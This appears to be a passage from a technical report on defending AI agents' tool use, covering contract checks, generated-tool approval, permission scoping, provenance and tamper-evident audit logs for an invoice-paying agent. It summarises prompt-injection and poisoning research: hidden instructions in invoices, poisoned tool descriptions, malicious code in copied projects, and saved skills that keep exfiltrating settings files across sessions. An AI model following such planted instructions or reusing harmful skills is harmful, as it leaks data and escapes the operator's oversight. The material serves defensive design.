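| 1. Contract exists | `invoice.lookup` | `invoice.lookup` | Allow |
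| 2. Version | 1 | 1 | Allow |
| 3. Tool name | `lookup_invoice` | `lookup_invoice` | Allow |
| 4. Scopes | `invoices:read` | `invoices:read` | Allow |
| 5. Input schema | `invoice_id` only | `invoice_id` and `context` | Block |
| 6. API file | Stored digest | Matched at startup | Allow |
| 7. Side effects | Read only | Read only | Allow |
| 8. Confirmation | Not required | None given | Allow |
| 9. Size | Up to 2,000 bytes | 640 bytes | Allow |
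| 10. Audit class | Sensitive | Internal | Review |

The program runs the remaining checks after one fails and returns the most severe outcome, here a block, with both problems listed. By default, an oversized call would have produced only a warning. The model followed the new definition correctly, but the contract still contains the January schema, so the conversation summary in `context` doesn't reach the supplier. The check would be particularly useful in front of Apollo's server, which doesn't enforce the input schemas of its predefined tools.

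### Results on 45 constructed cases

Gupta wrote 35 unsafe calls and 10 safe ones. The full set of checks flagged all 35 unsafe calls (29 blocks, 3 reviews and 3 warnings) and blocked none of the safe ones. Checking the input schema alone caught 8 of the unsafe calls. The average delay was 0.18 milliseconds, although the timer counted only whole milliseconds and the test ran on a single developer's machine.

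Gupta designed the unsafe calls to break the rules that the program checks, so the perfect score shows little more than that the code works as intended, much as passing unit tests would. The comparison with schema checking has the same weakness, since Gupta wrote only 8 of the 35 calls to break the input schema. Ten safe calls are far too few to estimate how often the program would interrupt real work. Gupta suggests first running it in a "shadow" mode, which records what it would have blocked but lets every call through.

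None of the 45 cases included an altered API file. In a separate test, Gupta edited a file while the program was running, and the program blocked the affected tools only after a restart. The file is the operator's own stored copy, so it still matches if the supplier publishes a new API file or changes the service without updating the file. The operator has to find out about those changes some other way.

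The program returns a decision but relies on its host to stop the call. It sends even a "block" as an ordinary successful response, which a carelessly written host might treat as permission. It also relies on the host for information about side effects and audit class, and skips those checks if the information is missing. Gupta acknowledges that a tool can pass every check if it keeps its name, schema and read-only label while its code starts writing records. The invoice server's hidden copying to a second address would also pass.

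### Running the generator again

A generator that follows fixed rules should always produce the same tools from the same API file, settings and version of the generator, so anyone can repeat the process and compare the results. Operators can't check handwritten tools this way, and a model that writes tools may produce different ones from the same inputs.

For the accounts agent, the operator would keep the API file and the generator's settings in source control, and pin the generator and its dependencies with a lock file. At each release, a clean machine would run the generator, and software would compare the new definitions and code with the approved ones. The combination of changes helps to show what happened:

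- **The API file and the output both changed.** Somebody edited the API description, and a reviewer can read the edit beside its effect on the tool.
- **Only the output changed.** The generator or one of its dependencies is different, or somebody altered the output by hand. The operator should find out which before releasing it.
- **Only the API file changed.** The generator doesn't use that part of the file, so the agent's tools are the same as before.

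DataStax, a database company, already does part of this. Its software starts the company's MCP server in isolation, computes a digest of every tool definition, and compares the digests with a lock file stored alongside the code. Any difference fails the build and appears as a change for a colleague to review. The check covers only the definitions, so it would miss a new address under `servers`. Operators who generate tools should also compare the generated code.

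This moves the trust boundary back to the generator's code and its inputs. Reviewers can examine each version of the generator once and then concentrate on the API file, which is usually shorter than the generated code. They still have to read the descriptions in that file, because the generator will copy a poisoned description into the tool. The method also fails if the generator downloads the API file each time it starts, because the file may change between runs.

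A supplier that runs its own remote server may not say how it generates its tools. But if it publishes an API file, the operator can generate a small server from that file and connect the agent to it instead of the supplier's. The operator probably loses little by doing this, since most official servers add so little to the API. If the supplier then rewords a description, the operator can see the change by comparing the new file with the old one, and the agent keeps using the old wording until somebody approves the new one.

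## Agents that write their own tools

When a language model writes the tools, somebody has to judge each one by its own code and behaviour, because an operator can't check it by running the model again and comparing the results. The agent may need to use the tool a minute after writing it.

Two projects from 2023 established the practice of having agents write their own tools. Voyager, an agent that played the video game Minecraft, wrote short programs for things it had learned to do and saved them in a library for later. In *Large Language Models as Tool Makers*, a strong model wrote reusable tools for a cheaper model to use.

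### Tools for a single task

Xia, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Live-SWE-agent*, describe an agent that fixes reported problems in software projects. It starts with only a command line and makes its other tools as it works:

1. The agent receives the project's code and a description of the problem.
2. At each step, the model either runs a command or writes a tool, which is simply a script saved in the working environment.
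3. To use the tool, the model runs the script with arguments and reads the output.
4. After every step, the surrounding software asks the model to look back over its work and decide whether a new or revised tool would help.
5. When the agent submits its fix, the system discards the tools.

The model tests each tool informally, by using it, and rewrites it if it doesn't work. One of the agent's editing tools prints a warning when it can't find the text to replace, whereas the standard command reports success even then. Another tool displays library catalogue records that ordinary commands can't read.

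On a benchmark of 500 problems, the agent solved 75.4% with Claude 4.5 Sonnet, compared with 70.6% for the same basic agent without tool creation. The average cost rose from $0.56 to $0.68 per problem. On a subset of 50 problems, the gain was larger, from 62% to 76%, but that is a difference of only seven problems. On the same subset, GPT-5-Nano fell from 44% to 14% because it often got stuck in a loop. Forbidding tool creation would therefore have lowered Claude's score by about five points and raised GPT-5-Nano's.

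### The value of keeping them

*Yunjue Agent Tech Report* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that answers research questions and saves the tools it writes in a library, which starts empty. For each question, a manager model searches the library for suitable tools and has a developer model write any that are missing. After each batch of questions, one model groups similar tools and another merges each group into a single tool.

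The agent created 97 tools while working through 2,500 questions. With that library, it needed no new tools for two other benchmarks, whereas it had written 13 for one and 16 for the other when starting with no tools.

On 200 questions, a plain model that wrote fresh Python code for each one got 40.0% right, while the agent with saved tools got between 47.5% and 51.5%, depending on the batch size. Fresh code ran successfully 81.8% of the time, and the saved tools succeeded in over 99% of calls. The agent also had separate models for planning and tool writing, so saving tools may not explain the whole gain. Still, a rule that let agents write code but never keep it would probably sacrifice something useful.

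A skill is a saved written procedure, sometimes with scripts attached, that an agent follows in later tasks. *SkillsBench* (2026) found that skills written by the agents themselves lowered success by 8.1 to 11.5 points compared with no skills, while skills curated by people raised it by 18.2 to 24.8. *SkillGenBench* (2026) points out that the agents in that comparison wrote each skill for one known task and used it immediately, so the result is weak evidence about general skill libraries.

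Repeated revision seems to fix the poor performance of skills that agents write in one pass. In *Skill∞* (2026), which used GPT-6 Luna, agents succeeded in 60.7% of trials with automatically refined skills, 56.4% with human-curated skills, 45.5% with no skills and 42.9% with skills they had written in one pass. This complicates change control, because the version worth keeping may be the fifth, and approval of the first wouldn't cover it.

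### How far a mistake can travel

The length of time that an agent keeps its code determines who else a mistake can affect:

| What the agent does with the code | Who may rely on it |
|---|---|
| Runs it once | The agent, for one step |
| Keeps it until the task ends | The agent, for the rest of the task |
| Saves it in its own library | The same agent in later tasks, perhaps for other users |
| Publishes it | Other agents and their operators |

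A script that runs only once can still do serious damage, such as deleting a year's invoices. *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes a system that scans model-written code for calls to sensitive tools. If it finds any, the system pauses until somebody approves them, unless the operator has configured automatic approval.

The opposite extreme is to publish the tools that agents write. Alita, a general-purpose agent, searches the web for code, copies public projects and turns them into MCP servers. It answered 75.15% of the questions in GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, on its first attempt, according to *Phronix* (2026). *MCP-Zero* (2025) suggests that agents could register tools built this way for the whole community. But a shared library can put people at risk even if they never asked for a new tool. *SoK* (2026), a study of agent skills, warns that one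 customer's skill may reach another customer's data.

### The misevolution experiment

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, use the term "misevolution" for harm that develops as an agent changes itself. To study tools, they gave 25 pairs of tasks to agents built on eight models. The first task in each pair was harmless and gave the agent a reason to write a tool, such as one for unpacking an archive file. The second needed similar work in a situation where a known kind of coding flaw would matter, such as an archive containing a file crafted to unpack outside the chosen folder. A language model then judged whether the agent had done the second task safely.

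On average, the agents acted unsafely in 65.5% of cases, ranging from 56% with Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76% with GPT-4o. (The paper's introduction gives a figure of over 76%, but that fits only the worst model.) In 34.5% of all cases the tool itself was flawed, and in 31.0% the tool was sound but the agent used it without a check that the situation required. A perfect review of every tool when it was written would therefore have missed almost half the unsafe cases.

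With 25 cases, each one counts for four percentage points, so most differences between models mean little. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first but was also the judge, which makes its result a bit less impressive. The main results show that these models often wrote and used tools carelessly when nobody was attacking the first task, though newer models may do better. They don't show that saving tools made things worse, because they don't compare agents that reused tools with agents that wrote new code for the second task.

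The researchers separately tested agents that build tools from other people's code, as Alita does. They hid malicious code in copies of eight popular projects, making 371 samples. The most cautious of six models refused to turn the code into a tool only 7.28% of the time. Telling that model to assess the project's safety first raised its refusal rate to 69.0%, but nearly a third of the samples still got through.

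### Harm that outlasts the request

*Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a skill saved during a malicious task could cause harm when reused in a harmless one. In the paper's example, a user asks a coding agent to set up an automatic script that sends private settings files to an outside address, and to save this as the team's standard. Many tasks later, someone asks for the standard scripts in a new copy of the project. The agent follows the saved skill and sends out the settings again.

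The researchers wrote 525 tasks in 25 sequences. Each sequence alternated malicious tasks with related harmless ones and ended with three harmless tasks in a new session. The researchers erased everything between tasks except the skill library, so new harm in the final session had to come from the library. They tried 21 combinations of agents and methods for saving skills, all running on MiniMax-M2.7.

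All 21 combinations saved unsafe skills, and 15 carried harm into the new session. Saving skills also improved the agents' work on harmless tasks in 15 combinations, so an operator who measured only task success could easily choose a dangerous method. Nine of the 21 tasks in each sequence were malicious, far more than most company agents would see. The experiment shows that saved skills can carry harm into a new session, but it doesn't measure how often anyone would exploit this.

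Mao and colleagues then added checks at two points. When an agent writes a skill, a reviewing model marks the unsafe parts, and a second component may delete or narrow them but not add text. When the agent later looks for a skill, the system ranks risky ones lower and retires those that keep causing harm. In tests on one agent, OpenClaw, these checks cut harm in the new session from 21.3% to 4.0%.

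They also removed some steps that later tasks needed. A second version of the defence cut harm by 16.0 points and kept success in the new session within 1.3 points of the undefended agent's. Both versions are more lenient than a production system should be. In the basic version, if the repair fails, the original skill still enters the library with the review attached. The operator of an accounts agent should keep such a skill out of the library.

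In *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested Hermes, an open-source agent that saves its own skills. They tried 40 attacks through the process the agent uses to change itself. All 40 persisted, and the agent's security scanner blocked only one.

### From proposal to approved tool

Suppose an employee asks the accounts agent to match June's invoices with the payments in the bank's records. The agent has no tool for this, so the model writes one:

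```python
def match_payments(invoices, payments):
    matches = []
    for inv in invoices:
        for pay in payments:
            same_amount = pay["amount"] == inv["amount"]
            if same_amount and inv["id"] in pay["reference"]:
                matches.append((inv["id"], pay["id"]))
    return matches
```

The code runs without errors, but it has a bug. It looks for the invoice number anywhere in the payment reference, so a payment for INV-20417 also matches INV-2041 if the amounts are equal. Li and colleagues chose tools as the starting point for self-improvement partly because a program either succeeds or reports an error, but that signal would not reveal this bug.

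A safer process puts the trust boundary between the model that writes the tool and everything that relies on it:

1. **The generator proposes.** The model submits the code, a tool definition and a list of the permissions it wants.
2. **The host treats the proposal as untrusted.** It doesn't pass the definition to an agent or run the code outside a sandbox.
3. **The host checks the definition and the code.** Software validates the input schema and looks for forbidden operations, such as opening a network connection. A reviewing model can look for hidden instructions and coding flaws.
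4. **The tool runs on test data without live credentials.** The operator supplies invented invoices and payments with known answers, including two invoices with overlapping numbers. The bug shows up here.
5. **The tool expires with the task.** Once the corrected version passes, the agent can use it for June's matching. The host deletes it when the task ends.
6. **An identity other than the generator approves any wider use.** This could be a member of the finance systems team, signing in with an account that the agent can't use.

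Researchers have tested the middle of this sequence more than the beginning or end. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety*, built a system that writes small programs to detect dangerous actions by agents. By default, it runs each new program in an isolated container and then has a model audit it for ten kinds of security flaw. The system tries to repair a flawed program up to three times and discards it if it still fails. This process is close to steps 2 to 4 and considerably reduced the share of flawed programs.

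Shao and colleagues proposed a similar pair of checks but didn't test them. A scan would run when the agent saves a tool, and a model would review the tool when the agent reuses it. Mao and colleagues' defence provides the closest test of checking at both points, though it covers skills rather than executable tools.

Live-SWE-agent already discards its tools after each task, but Xia and colleagues measured only how well it solved problems, not whether discarding them prevented harm. None of these studies tested approval by a separate identity. The case for that step comes from ordinary financial practice, where the employee who requests a payment doesn't also approve it.

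### Permissions for a generated tool

A generated tool should hold only permissions that both the task and the operator's policy for generated tools allow. In symbols:

`tool permissions ⊆ task permissions ∩ generated-tool policy`

The sign ∩ means what two sets have in common, and ⊆ means that the tool may have all of that or less. For `match_payments`, the rule might work out like this:

| Permission | Task allows it | Policy allows it | Tool may have it |
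|---|---|---|---|
| Read June's invoices | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Read June's bank payments | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Write a list of proposed matches | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mark an invoice as paid | Yes | No | No |
| Read exchange rates | No | Yes | No |
| Send a payment | No | No | No |

The fourth row shows why the operator needs both conditions. The employee wants the agent to mark matched invoices as paid, so the task includes that permission, but the policy reserves changes to the accounts for reviewed tools. The agent therefore has to pass the proposed matches to an existing tool, which can compare each one with the invoice and the bank record before changing anything. If `match_payments` calls another tool, the same limits should apply to that call. Otherwise `match_payments` could use `pay_invoice` to do what it isn't allowed to do directly.

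*A Hybrid Dependency-Aware Framework for Task Decomposition and Dynamic Agent Generation* (2026) applies the same principle to agents that move databases from one system to another. The agents get tools from a fixed list according to their role, and a newly created agent gets no new privileges. A component that tests new database code can reach only an isolated copy of the database.

The operator has to enforce the limits outside the model. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) recommends that a separate service issue a short-lived credential for each operation. *Permission Denied* (2026) describes limits built into the operating system: a proxy that controls network access, read-only files outside a small workspace, and a user account without administrator rights. A tool that tries to exceed these limits gets an error.

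This protection doesn't depend on anyone understanding the tool's code. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that an agent can't misuse a credential it was never given, however capable it becomes. It also concludes that computing permissions for each task is feasible, because each task arrives as text that software can read.

Deciding which permissions a task needs is harder than enforcing them. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that a task's limits can be ambiguous and that a manipulated prompt may lead an agent to request more access than the user intended. If one of June's invoices contains a hidden instruction, the model could request access to the whole archive after reading it. The host should therefore work out the task's permissions from the employee's request before the model opens any invoices.

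Operators also tend to grant too many permissions. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites an analysis of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub in which 99.8% had more privileges than they needed. *Aletheia* (2026) offers a mechanical way to find unneeded permissions, designed for the rules that software projects give to coding agents. The method removes a requested permission, reruns the task and checks whether the result is still correct. An operator could do the same with `match_payments` in the sandbox. If the tool requested permission to read supplier contracts but still matched every test invoice without it, the operator wouldn't grant it.

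### Signatures and provenance

If the model that writes a tool also controls the signing key, it can sign anything it writes. Suppose an invoice containing malicious instructions leads the model to add a line that also copies the bank references into the match list. The model's signature on that code would be valid. It would still reveal later edits to the saved file, but it wouldn't show that anyone else had checked the code.

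A service separate from the generator should hold the approval key and sign a tool only after it has passed the checks. The generator can sign its proposals with its own key to identify them, as long as no host treats that signature as permission to run the tool.

The approver also needs a provenance entry, a record of where the tool came from. For `match_payments`, it should contain at least:

- **The model and its exact version**, along with the instructions it had. If the operator later learns that one version tends to write a certain flaw, it can find every tool from that version.
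- **The inputs that the model read**, with a digest of each. If somebody discovers hidden instructions in an invoice, the operator can find the tools that the model wrote after reading it.
- **The tests that the tool passed**, with their version and author. A pass means less if the generator wrote the tests.
- **Digests of the code and definition**, so that the entry can't be attached to a different tool.
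- **The permissions, expiry date and approver.**

The host should fill in this entry from its own logs, because a model's account of what it read may be incomplete. Mao and colleagues' defence uses a similar record of each skill's origin, revisions, reviews and later results, which the reviewing model reads along with the skill. Their headline results cover the whole defence, so they don't show how much the record helped.

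### When the reviewer makes the same mistake

A second model that reviews a tool may miss the same errors as the model that wrote it, because both may have learned from the same flawed examples. A reviewer that treats the substring test in `match_payments` as normal will approve it.

Yang and colleagues provide the closest evidence. They call their audit independent, but the same underlying model writes and audits the programs, with different instructions. The writing instructions listed the ten kinds of flaw to avoid, yet on average over 20% of the first drafts contained one.

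Security researchers then inspected samples without seeing the auditor's verdicts. Adding up the results from three benchmarks gives these totals:

| | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Programs inspected | 360 | 360 |
| Flawed, according to people | 86 | 26 |
| Flawed programs that the auditor missed | 12 | 6 |

The auditor missed 14% of the flawed programs before repair and 23% after it. The rate would rise like this if the repairs removed mainly the flaws that the model could detect, but six misses after repair are too few to be sure. Even so, a model that reviews its own kind of work is evidently much better than no reviewer. The auditor flagged 25 of the repaired programs, which the system discards, and only 6 of the other 335, or about 2%, were flawed.

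The experiment didn't include an auditor built on a different model, so it can't show how many errors came from using a shared model. The human reviewers also looked for the same ten kinds of flaw as the auditor, so a program that was secure but gave wrong answers, like `match_payments`, could have passed both inspections.

Some checks avoid this problem because no model makes the decision. A sandbox without a network connection blocks an outgoing message whether or not the reviewer noticed the code that sends it. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) describes a system that rejects an agent at installation if the agent has a tool outside its permitted list. For `match_payments`, software could require that no payment appear in two matches. This would catch the bug whenever the data included both similarly numbered invoices, even if neither model had thought of that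 case.

Mechanical checks also have limits. Somebody has to choose the rule about payments, and a company that lets customers pay two invoices with one transfer would need a different one. Software also can't easily tell whether a tool's description is misleading. The operator's best protection against shared errors is probably a set of test cases worked out by hand by finance staff and kept from the generator. A different model can then review whatever the tests don't cover.

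### Approval for wider use

If employees ask for the same matching every month, writing a new tool each time wastes effort and risks a new mistake. Someone can instead propose `match_payments` for permanent use. It should go through the same approval as a tool from an outside supplier, with the provenance entry attached.

People may also stop reading prompts that ask them to promote a tool. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* reports one vendor's figure that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts, though many of those requests may have been reasonable. Promotion should come up much less often. Li and colleagues' agent created about one tool for every 26 questions, and it needed fewer new ones as its library grew. The host can handle temporary tools automatically, within the permission rule, so that people review only the few that will be kept.

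The approver should approve what a tool will be used for as well as its code. Shao and colleagues describe an agent that wrote a tool to remove personal details from customer data, using a fixed list of what counted as personal. The agent later used it on medical records, and the tool left in ages and postcodes that could identify patients. `match_payments` could fail in a similar way if the company opened a branch that invoices in dollars, because the code compares amounts without checking currencies. If the approval covered only euro accounts, the host would have to request approval again before the new branch used the tool.

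After promotion, the generator may no longer change the tool directly, but it can still propose revisions, which the studies of refined skills suggest are worth having. Each revision is a new candidate with its own digest, tests and provenance entry, and the host keeps using the approved version until somebody accepts the replacement. The same should apply when a system like Li and colleagues' merges two similar tools, because the merged code is new even if people had approved both originals.

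## Audit records of who changed a tool and what the agent saw

Suppose the accounts agent now has a payment tool, and in June it pays 8,400 euros for invoice INV-20417, which was for 8,400 Danish kroner (about 1,125 euros). The company's investigator wants to know which tool definitions the model read, who changed them, who approved the changes, and which other calls relied on the same text.

A plain log of tool calls is not enough to answer any of these questions. It contains a call to `lookup_invoice` followed by a call to `pay_invoice`, both with sensible arguments. A list of approved changes is not enough either, because it doesn't show which payments the agent made after it started using a new definition.

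### Two records joined by a digest

The operator can answer all four questions by keeping two kinds of record. The first is a change record, which the host writes when somebody decides on a new version of a tool:

```json
{
  "change_id": "change-118",
  "tool": "lookup_invoice",
  "author": "invoice publisher, release 1.4.3",
  "approver": "finance systems lead",
  "old_digest": "sha256:7c1e...",
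  "new_digest": "sha256:b94d...",
  "reason": "Publisher clarified the currency",
  "published": "2026-06-09T09:00Z",
  "first_seen": "2026-06-09T09:20Z",
  "approved": "2026-06-09T11:05Z"
}
```

The second is a call record, which the host writes every time the model calls a tool:

```json
{
  "call_id": "call-7731",
  "trace_id": "request-5502",
  "time": "2026-06-09T11:40Z",
  "caller": "employee 214, through agent copy A",
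  "tool": "lookup_invoice",
  "tool_definition_digest": "sha256:b94d...",
  "manifest_digest": "sha256:e07a...",
  "policy_snapshot_digest": "sha256:51cc...",
  "decision": "allow",
  "result": "stored separately as result-7731"
}
```

Both records contain the digest `b94d...`. The investigator can use it to trace a call to the change behind it, and from that change to find every other call that used the new definition.

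Nobody can turn a digest back into text, so the operator must also keep a copy of each definition and each policy, filed under its digest. Without those copies, the investigator would know that the definition had changed but not which sentence was new.

The `manifest_digest` covers all the tool definitions the model had at the time, because the description of one tool can change how the model uses another. The `trace_id` is the same for every call that served one request from an employee. *Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary* (Siddique, 2026) reports that MCP's July release formally specified a common format for such identifiers, W3C Trace Context, so operators can follow a request through gateways and servers from different suppliers.

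The author field is often the weakest part of the record because, unless the publisher signed the definition, an operator may know only that it came from the publisher's server. For a tool that a model wrote, this field should point to the tool's provenance entry.

### Assay's digest beside each decision

Assay, the program whose signing format appeared earlier, already produces part of the call record. Assay's *PLAN — P56b Tool Definition Digest Binding (Q2 2026)* (2026) describes how the program attaches a definition digest to each decision to allow a tool call, deny it or send it for approval. The feature works like this:

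1. Assay runs as a proxy between the host and the server, and reads the tool list when the server returns it.
2. For each tool, it keeps the name, the description and the whole input schema. It adds a label for the server only if two definitions would otherwise be indistinguishable.
3. It trims spaces from the ends of the description, puts the result in canonical JSON and computes a SHA-256 digest.
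4. When the model later calls the tool, Assay records the digest beside a second one, which identifies the policy in force.

The digest always comes with four other fields, which give the algorithm, the canonical form, the format version and the source of the definition. If Assay never observed the tool list, it leaves out all five fields. It doesn't infer a definition from the call, which would produce a digest of something nobody had reviewed. If the digest is missing, an investigator can't tell from the record whether the definition changed.

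According to the plan, this evidence has the usual limits of a digest, and a record with both digests doesn't mean that the policy approved the definition. The operator still needs the change record to find out who approved it.

Assay leaves the annotations out of this digest, so a publisher could add `readOnlyHint: true` and later calls would still carry the same digest. Assay's signatures do cover the annotations, and the plan recommends that signatures and decision digests eventually use the same fields. Adding the annotations to the digest would be better than removing them from the signatures.

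The definition that a proxy observes can also differ from the one the model receives. The host may replace a supplier's description with its own, or keep using older definitions in an ongoing conversation. An operator who controls the host should therefore compute the digests when the host assembles the model's context.

### Tracing the wrong payment

The investigator starts with the payment. The call record for `pay_invoice` has the same definition digest as every earlier payment, so that tool's definition hasn't changed. The investigator then uses the `trace_id` to find the lookup made for the same request, which has a new digest, `b94d...`. The change record for that digest is change-118. The stored texts of the lookup tool's old and new definitions differ by one sentence, "Amounts are in euros."

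The publisher had added the sentence because nearly all its customers' invoices are in euros. The finance systems lead approved it as a clarification. `lookup_invoice` returns an amount without a currency, so the agent had previously asked the employee for the currency whenever the supplier was foreign, but with the new description it had no reason to ask.

The investigator now has to find the other calls that the sentence could have affected, and the obvious method, searching by time, gives the wrong answer:

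| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 09:00 | The publisher releases the new description |
| 09:20 | The host's stored tool list has expired, so it fetches the new one. It keeps using the old definition and asks for approval |
| 11:05 | The finance systems lead approves the change |
| 11:06 | Agent copy A starts a new conversation with the new definition |
| 11:30 | Agent copy B finishes a batch of invoices that it began with the old definition, and switches to the new one |
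| 11:40 | Copy A looks up INV-20417 and pays it in euros |

Suppose the two copies looked up 60 invoices between 09:00 and the end of the day. Of those lookups, 35 came after the approval and 22 used the new definition. A search by time would return 38 unrelated calls if it started at publication, or 13 if it started at approval. A search for the new definition's digest would return only the 22. Three of those 22 invoices were in other currencies, and the agent had paid only one of the three, so the company can stop the other two payments.

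If the host had no approval step and one of its copies had a fresh tool list, the agent could instead have used the new sentence within seconds of its release. The publisher's clock may also be wrong, and a dishonest publisher can put any date on a release. The host should therefore record when it first received a definition and when a model first used it, and treat the publication time as the publisher's claim.

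None of this proves that the sentence caused the mistake. The investigator can test that by rerunning the employee's request in a test system several times with each stored definition. If the model asks about the currency with the old text and pays in euros with the new text, the explanation is probably right. The call record should include the model's exact version so that the test can use the same one, since a different model might not make the same error.

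### Chaining the entries

The finance systems lead might want change-118 to name a different approver. If the lead, or an administrator willing to help, can edit the log, the investigation may reach the wrong conclusion. Restricting who can write to the log helps, but an outsider must still trust the people who have access.

A log is tamper-evident if somebody can detect that its entries have changed. The simplest method is to include the previous entry's digest in each new one. In the table, H is a digest function such as SHA-256, and "+" means joining two pieces of data:

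| Entry | Contents | Digest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Approval of January's `lookup_invoice` | D1 = H(entry 1) |
| 2 | Approval of the new sentence, change-118 | D2 = H(entry 2 + D1) |
| 3 | Lookup of INV-20417, call-7731 | D3 = H(entry 3 + D2) |

If someone edits the approver's name in entry 2, the contents no longer match D2. Correcting D2 makes D3 wrong, and so on to the end of the log. Deleting or reordering entries in the middle breaks the chain in the same way.

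But an administrator who controls the whole log can edit an entry and quickly recompute every digest after it. The chain is useful only if somebody outside the administrator's control has a copy of a later digest. For example, the operator could send the latest digest to its external auditor every hour. If the administrator then edited an older entry, the recomputed chain wouldn't match the auditor's copy. The administrator could still rewrite entries added since the last digest was sent, or delete them from the end of the log, without being detected this way.

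### One record among a million

To check a single entry in a chain, the auditor has to recompute every digest from that entry to the next digest the auditor trusts. If the log has a million entries and the auditor trusts only the last digest, the auditor may have to process nearly all of them. The auditor would also see the contents of every entry processed, including other employees' requests.

A Merkle tree avoids both problems. The software computes a digest of each record, then joins the digests in pairs and computes a digest of each pair. It repeats the pairing step until one digest, the root, remains. For eight records, the tree has eight digests at the bottom, then four, then two, then the root.

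Suppose the auditor has the root and wants to check that record 3 is in the log. The operator sends record 3 and three digests: that of record 4, that of records 1 and 2 combined, and that of records 5 to 8 combined. The auditor then makes these calculations:

1. `H34 = H(H(record 3) + H4)`
2. `H1234 = H(H12 + H34)`
3. `root = H(H1234 + H5678)`

If the result matches the root the auditor already had, record 3 was in the log when the operator computed that root, and nobody has changed the record since. Changing it and still getting the same root would require two different inputs with the same digest, which nobody knows how to find for SHA-256.

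Each extra digest doubles the number of records the tree can hold, so a proof for n records needs about log₂ n digests. A million records need 20 digests, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, and at 32 bytes each these take up 640 bytes. A similar short proof can show that today's log contains all of yesterday's entries in the same order, so an auditor can follow a growing log without downloading it. Public signing logs use this structure too.

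### Calls that nobody recorded

Neither a chain nor a tree can reveal an event that never entered the log. If a developer connects the agent directly to the payment server, bypassing the logging proxy, the chain will still be consistent. These methods also can't detect an entry that was false when it was written. If the host records the wrong approver at 11:05, the digests prove only that the record hasn't changed since.

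An operator can make missing records less likely by giving the credentials for `pay_invoice` only to the component that writes the log. That component should save an entry before it sends a call, and refuse the call if the save fails. The agent then can't pay anyone without leaving a record, though a fault in the log will also stop payments.

The operator can also compare the log with records that others keep. The bank's statement lists every payment, whether or not the host logged it, so a payment with no matching call record is a clear warning. Lookups are harder to check because they leave no trace at the bank, but the supplier's server may have its own log of them, which the operator could ask for.

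### Confidential MCP

An outsider who checks the operator's log still has to trust the software that wrote it. Confidential MCP is meant to remove most of the need for that trust. Siddique describes the design in an article for the Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts MCP, and the open-source program cMCP implements it.

The design relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected area inside a processor. The processor encrypts the area's memory, so the machine's owner can't read or alter what runs there. It also supports remote attestation of the code it has loaded, and anyone can check the signature against the chip maker's published keys. With cMCP, a tool call goes through these steps:

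1. Before any calls, the system includes a digest of the written policy in the attestation.
2. The agent sends its call to cMCP instead of to the tool.
3. Inside the protected area, cMCP checks the call against the policy and allows it, blocks it or removes part of it.
4. It adds the call and the decision to an audit chain protected by the hardware.
5. It issues a signed record, which an outsider can check offline.

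If the company and the supplier disagreed about the kroner payment, the supplier could verify which policy had allowed it without relying on the company's administrators. The policy digest also shows whether someone had temporarily replaced the policy with a looser one.

According to Siddique's article, cMCP by default signs one record for all the calls in a session, and it signs each call separately only if the operator turns that on. The records cover which tools the agent called, how the policy decided each call and which policy was loaded. They don't yet cover what the tool's server did, so they wouldn't show if the server secretly copied invoices to a second address.

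Tool definitions aren't on Siddique's list either. An operator who wants evidence of what the model read would need to add a definition digest like Assay's to the signed record.

An attestation also can't show that a policy is good, and it is reliable only if the chip maker, the processor's firmware and the measured code are all sound. The design assumes that attackers have no physical access to the machine. The TEE.fail attack extracted attestation keys from fully updated AMD and Intel systems with equipment that cost less than $1,000. Outsiders therefore have to trust a company that runs cMCP in its own server room not to do the same. An attestation from a large cloud provider's data centre is probably better evidence, because the company can't get at the hardware.

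cMCP is still a developer preview. Its developers have tested the program that checks the records against real attestations from AMD hardware on Microsoft's cloud and Intel hardware on Google's. They are also working on placing records in a public log. The program can run without special hardware, which is useful for trying it out but leaves the operator able to alter what it does.

Siddique expects the record format to stay open while commercial authorities vouch for records at scale, as certificate authorities do for websites. He acknowledges that this could concentrate power in a few companies. For the accounts agent, sending a digest to an auditor every hour is probably enough. Confidential MCP makes more sense when two companies' agents deal with each other and neither company accepts the other's logs.

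### Audit trails in MCP's plans

MCP has no standard audit record. Its March roadmap listed audit trails first among the problems that companies were running into (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Audit trails fall under enterprise readiness, which the maintainers called the least defined of their four priorities. They said they wanted the people with these problems to help define the work. Enterprise readiness had no working group, and the maintainers expected most of the results to be optional extensions.

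In the next roadmap, which WorkOS dates to 22 August, Model Context Protocol (2026) reports that the enterprise work in the July release was mostly better authorization. The new list of five priorities includes agent identity but doesn't mention audit trails. Standard identities would make the caller field more reliable, particularly when one agent delegates work to another, but they wouldn't show which tool definition the agent had read. Operators who want to record that will have to choose their own format for now, and may have to convert their records later.

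### The EU AI Act and a changed tool

The EU's AI Act requires logs only for high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires these systems to be able to record events automatically over their lifetime. The logs must help identify situations that could make the system a risk or lead to a "substantial modification", and must support monitoring after release.

The duty isn't in force yet. European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, sets two dates:

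- **2 December 2027** for systems used for purposes listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, education and law enforcement.
- **2 August 2028** for systems covered through product safety laws, such as safety components of certain products.

The accounts agent is probably outside both groups. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act* (2026), under the Commission's draft guidelines a system can't be high-risk under Annex III unless its intended purpose is listed there, and paying suppliers' invoices doesn't appear to be. But the drafts also treat linked systems with a joint purpose as one system, so a company that gave its agent a tool for ranking job applicants couldn't avoid the rules by calling the tool a separate product.

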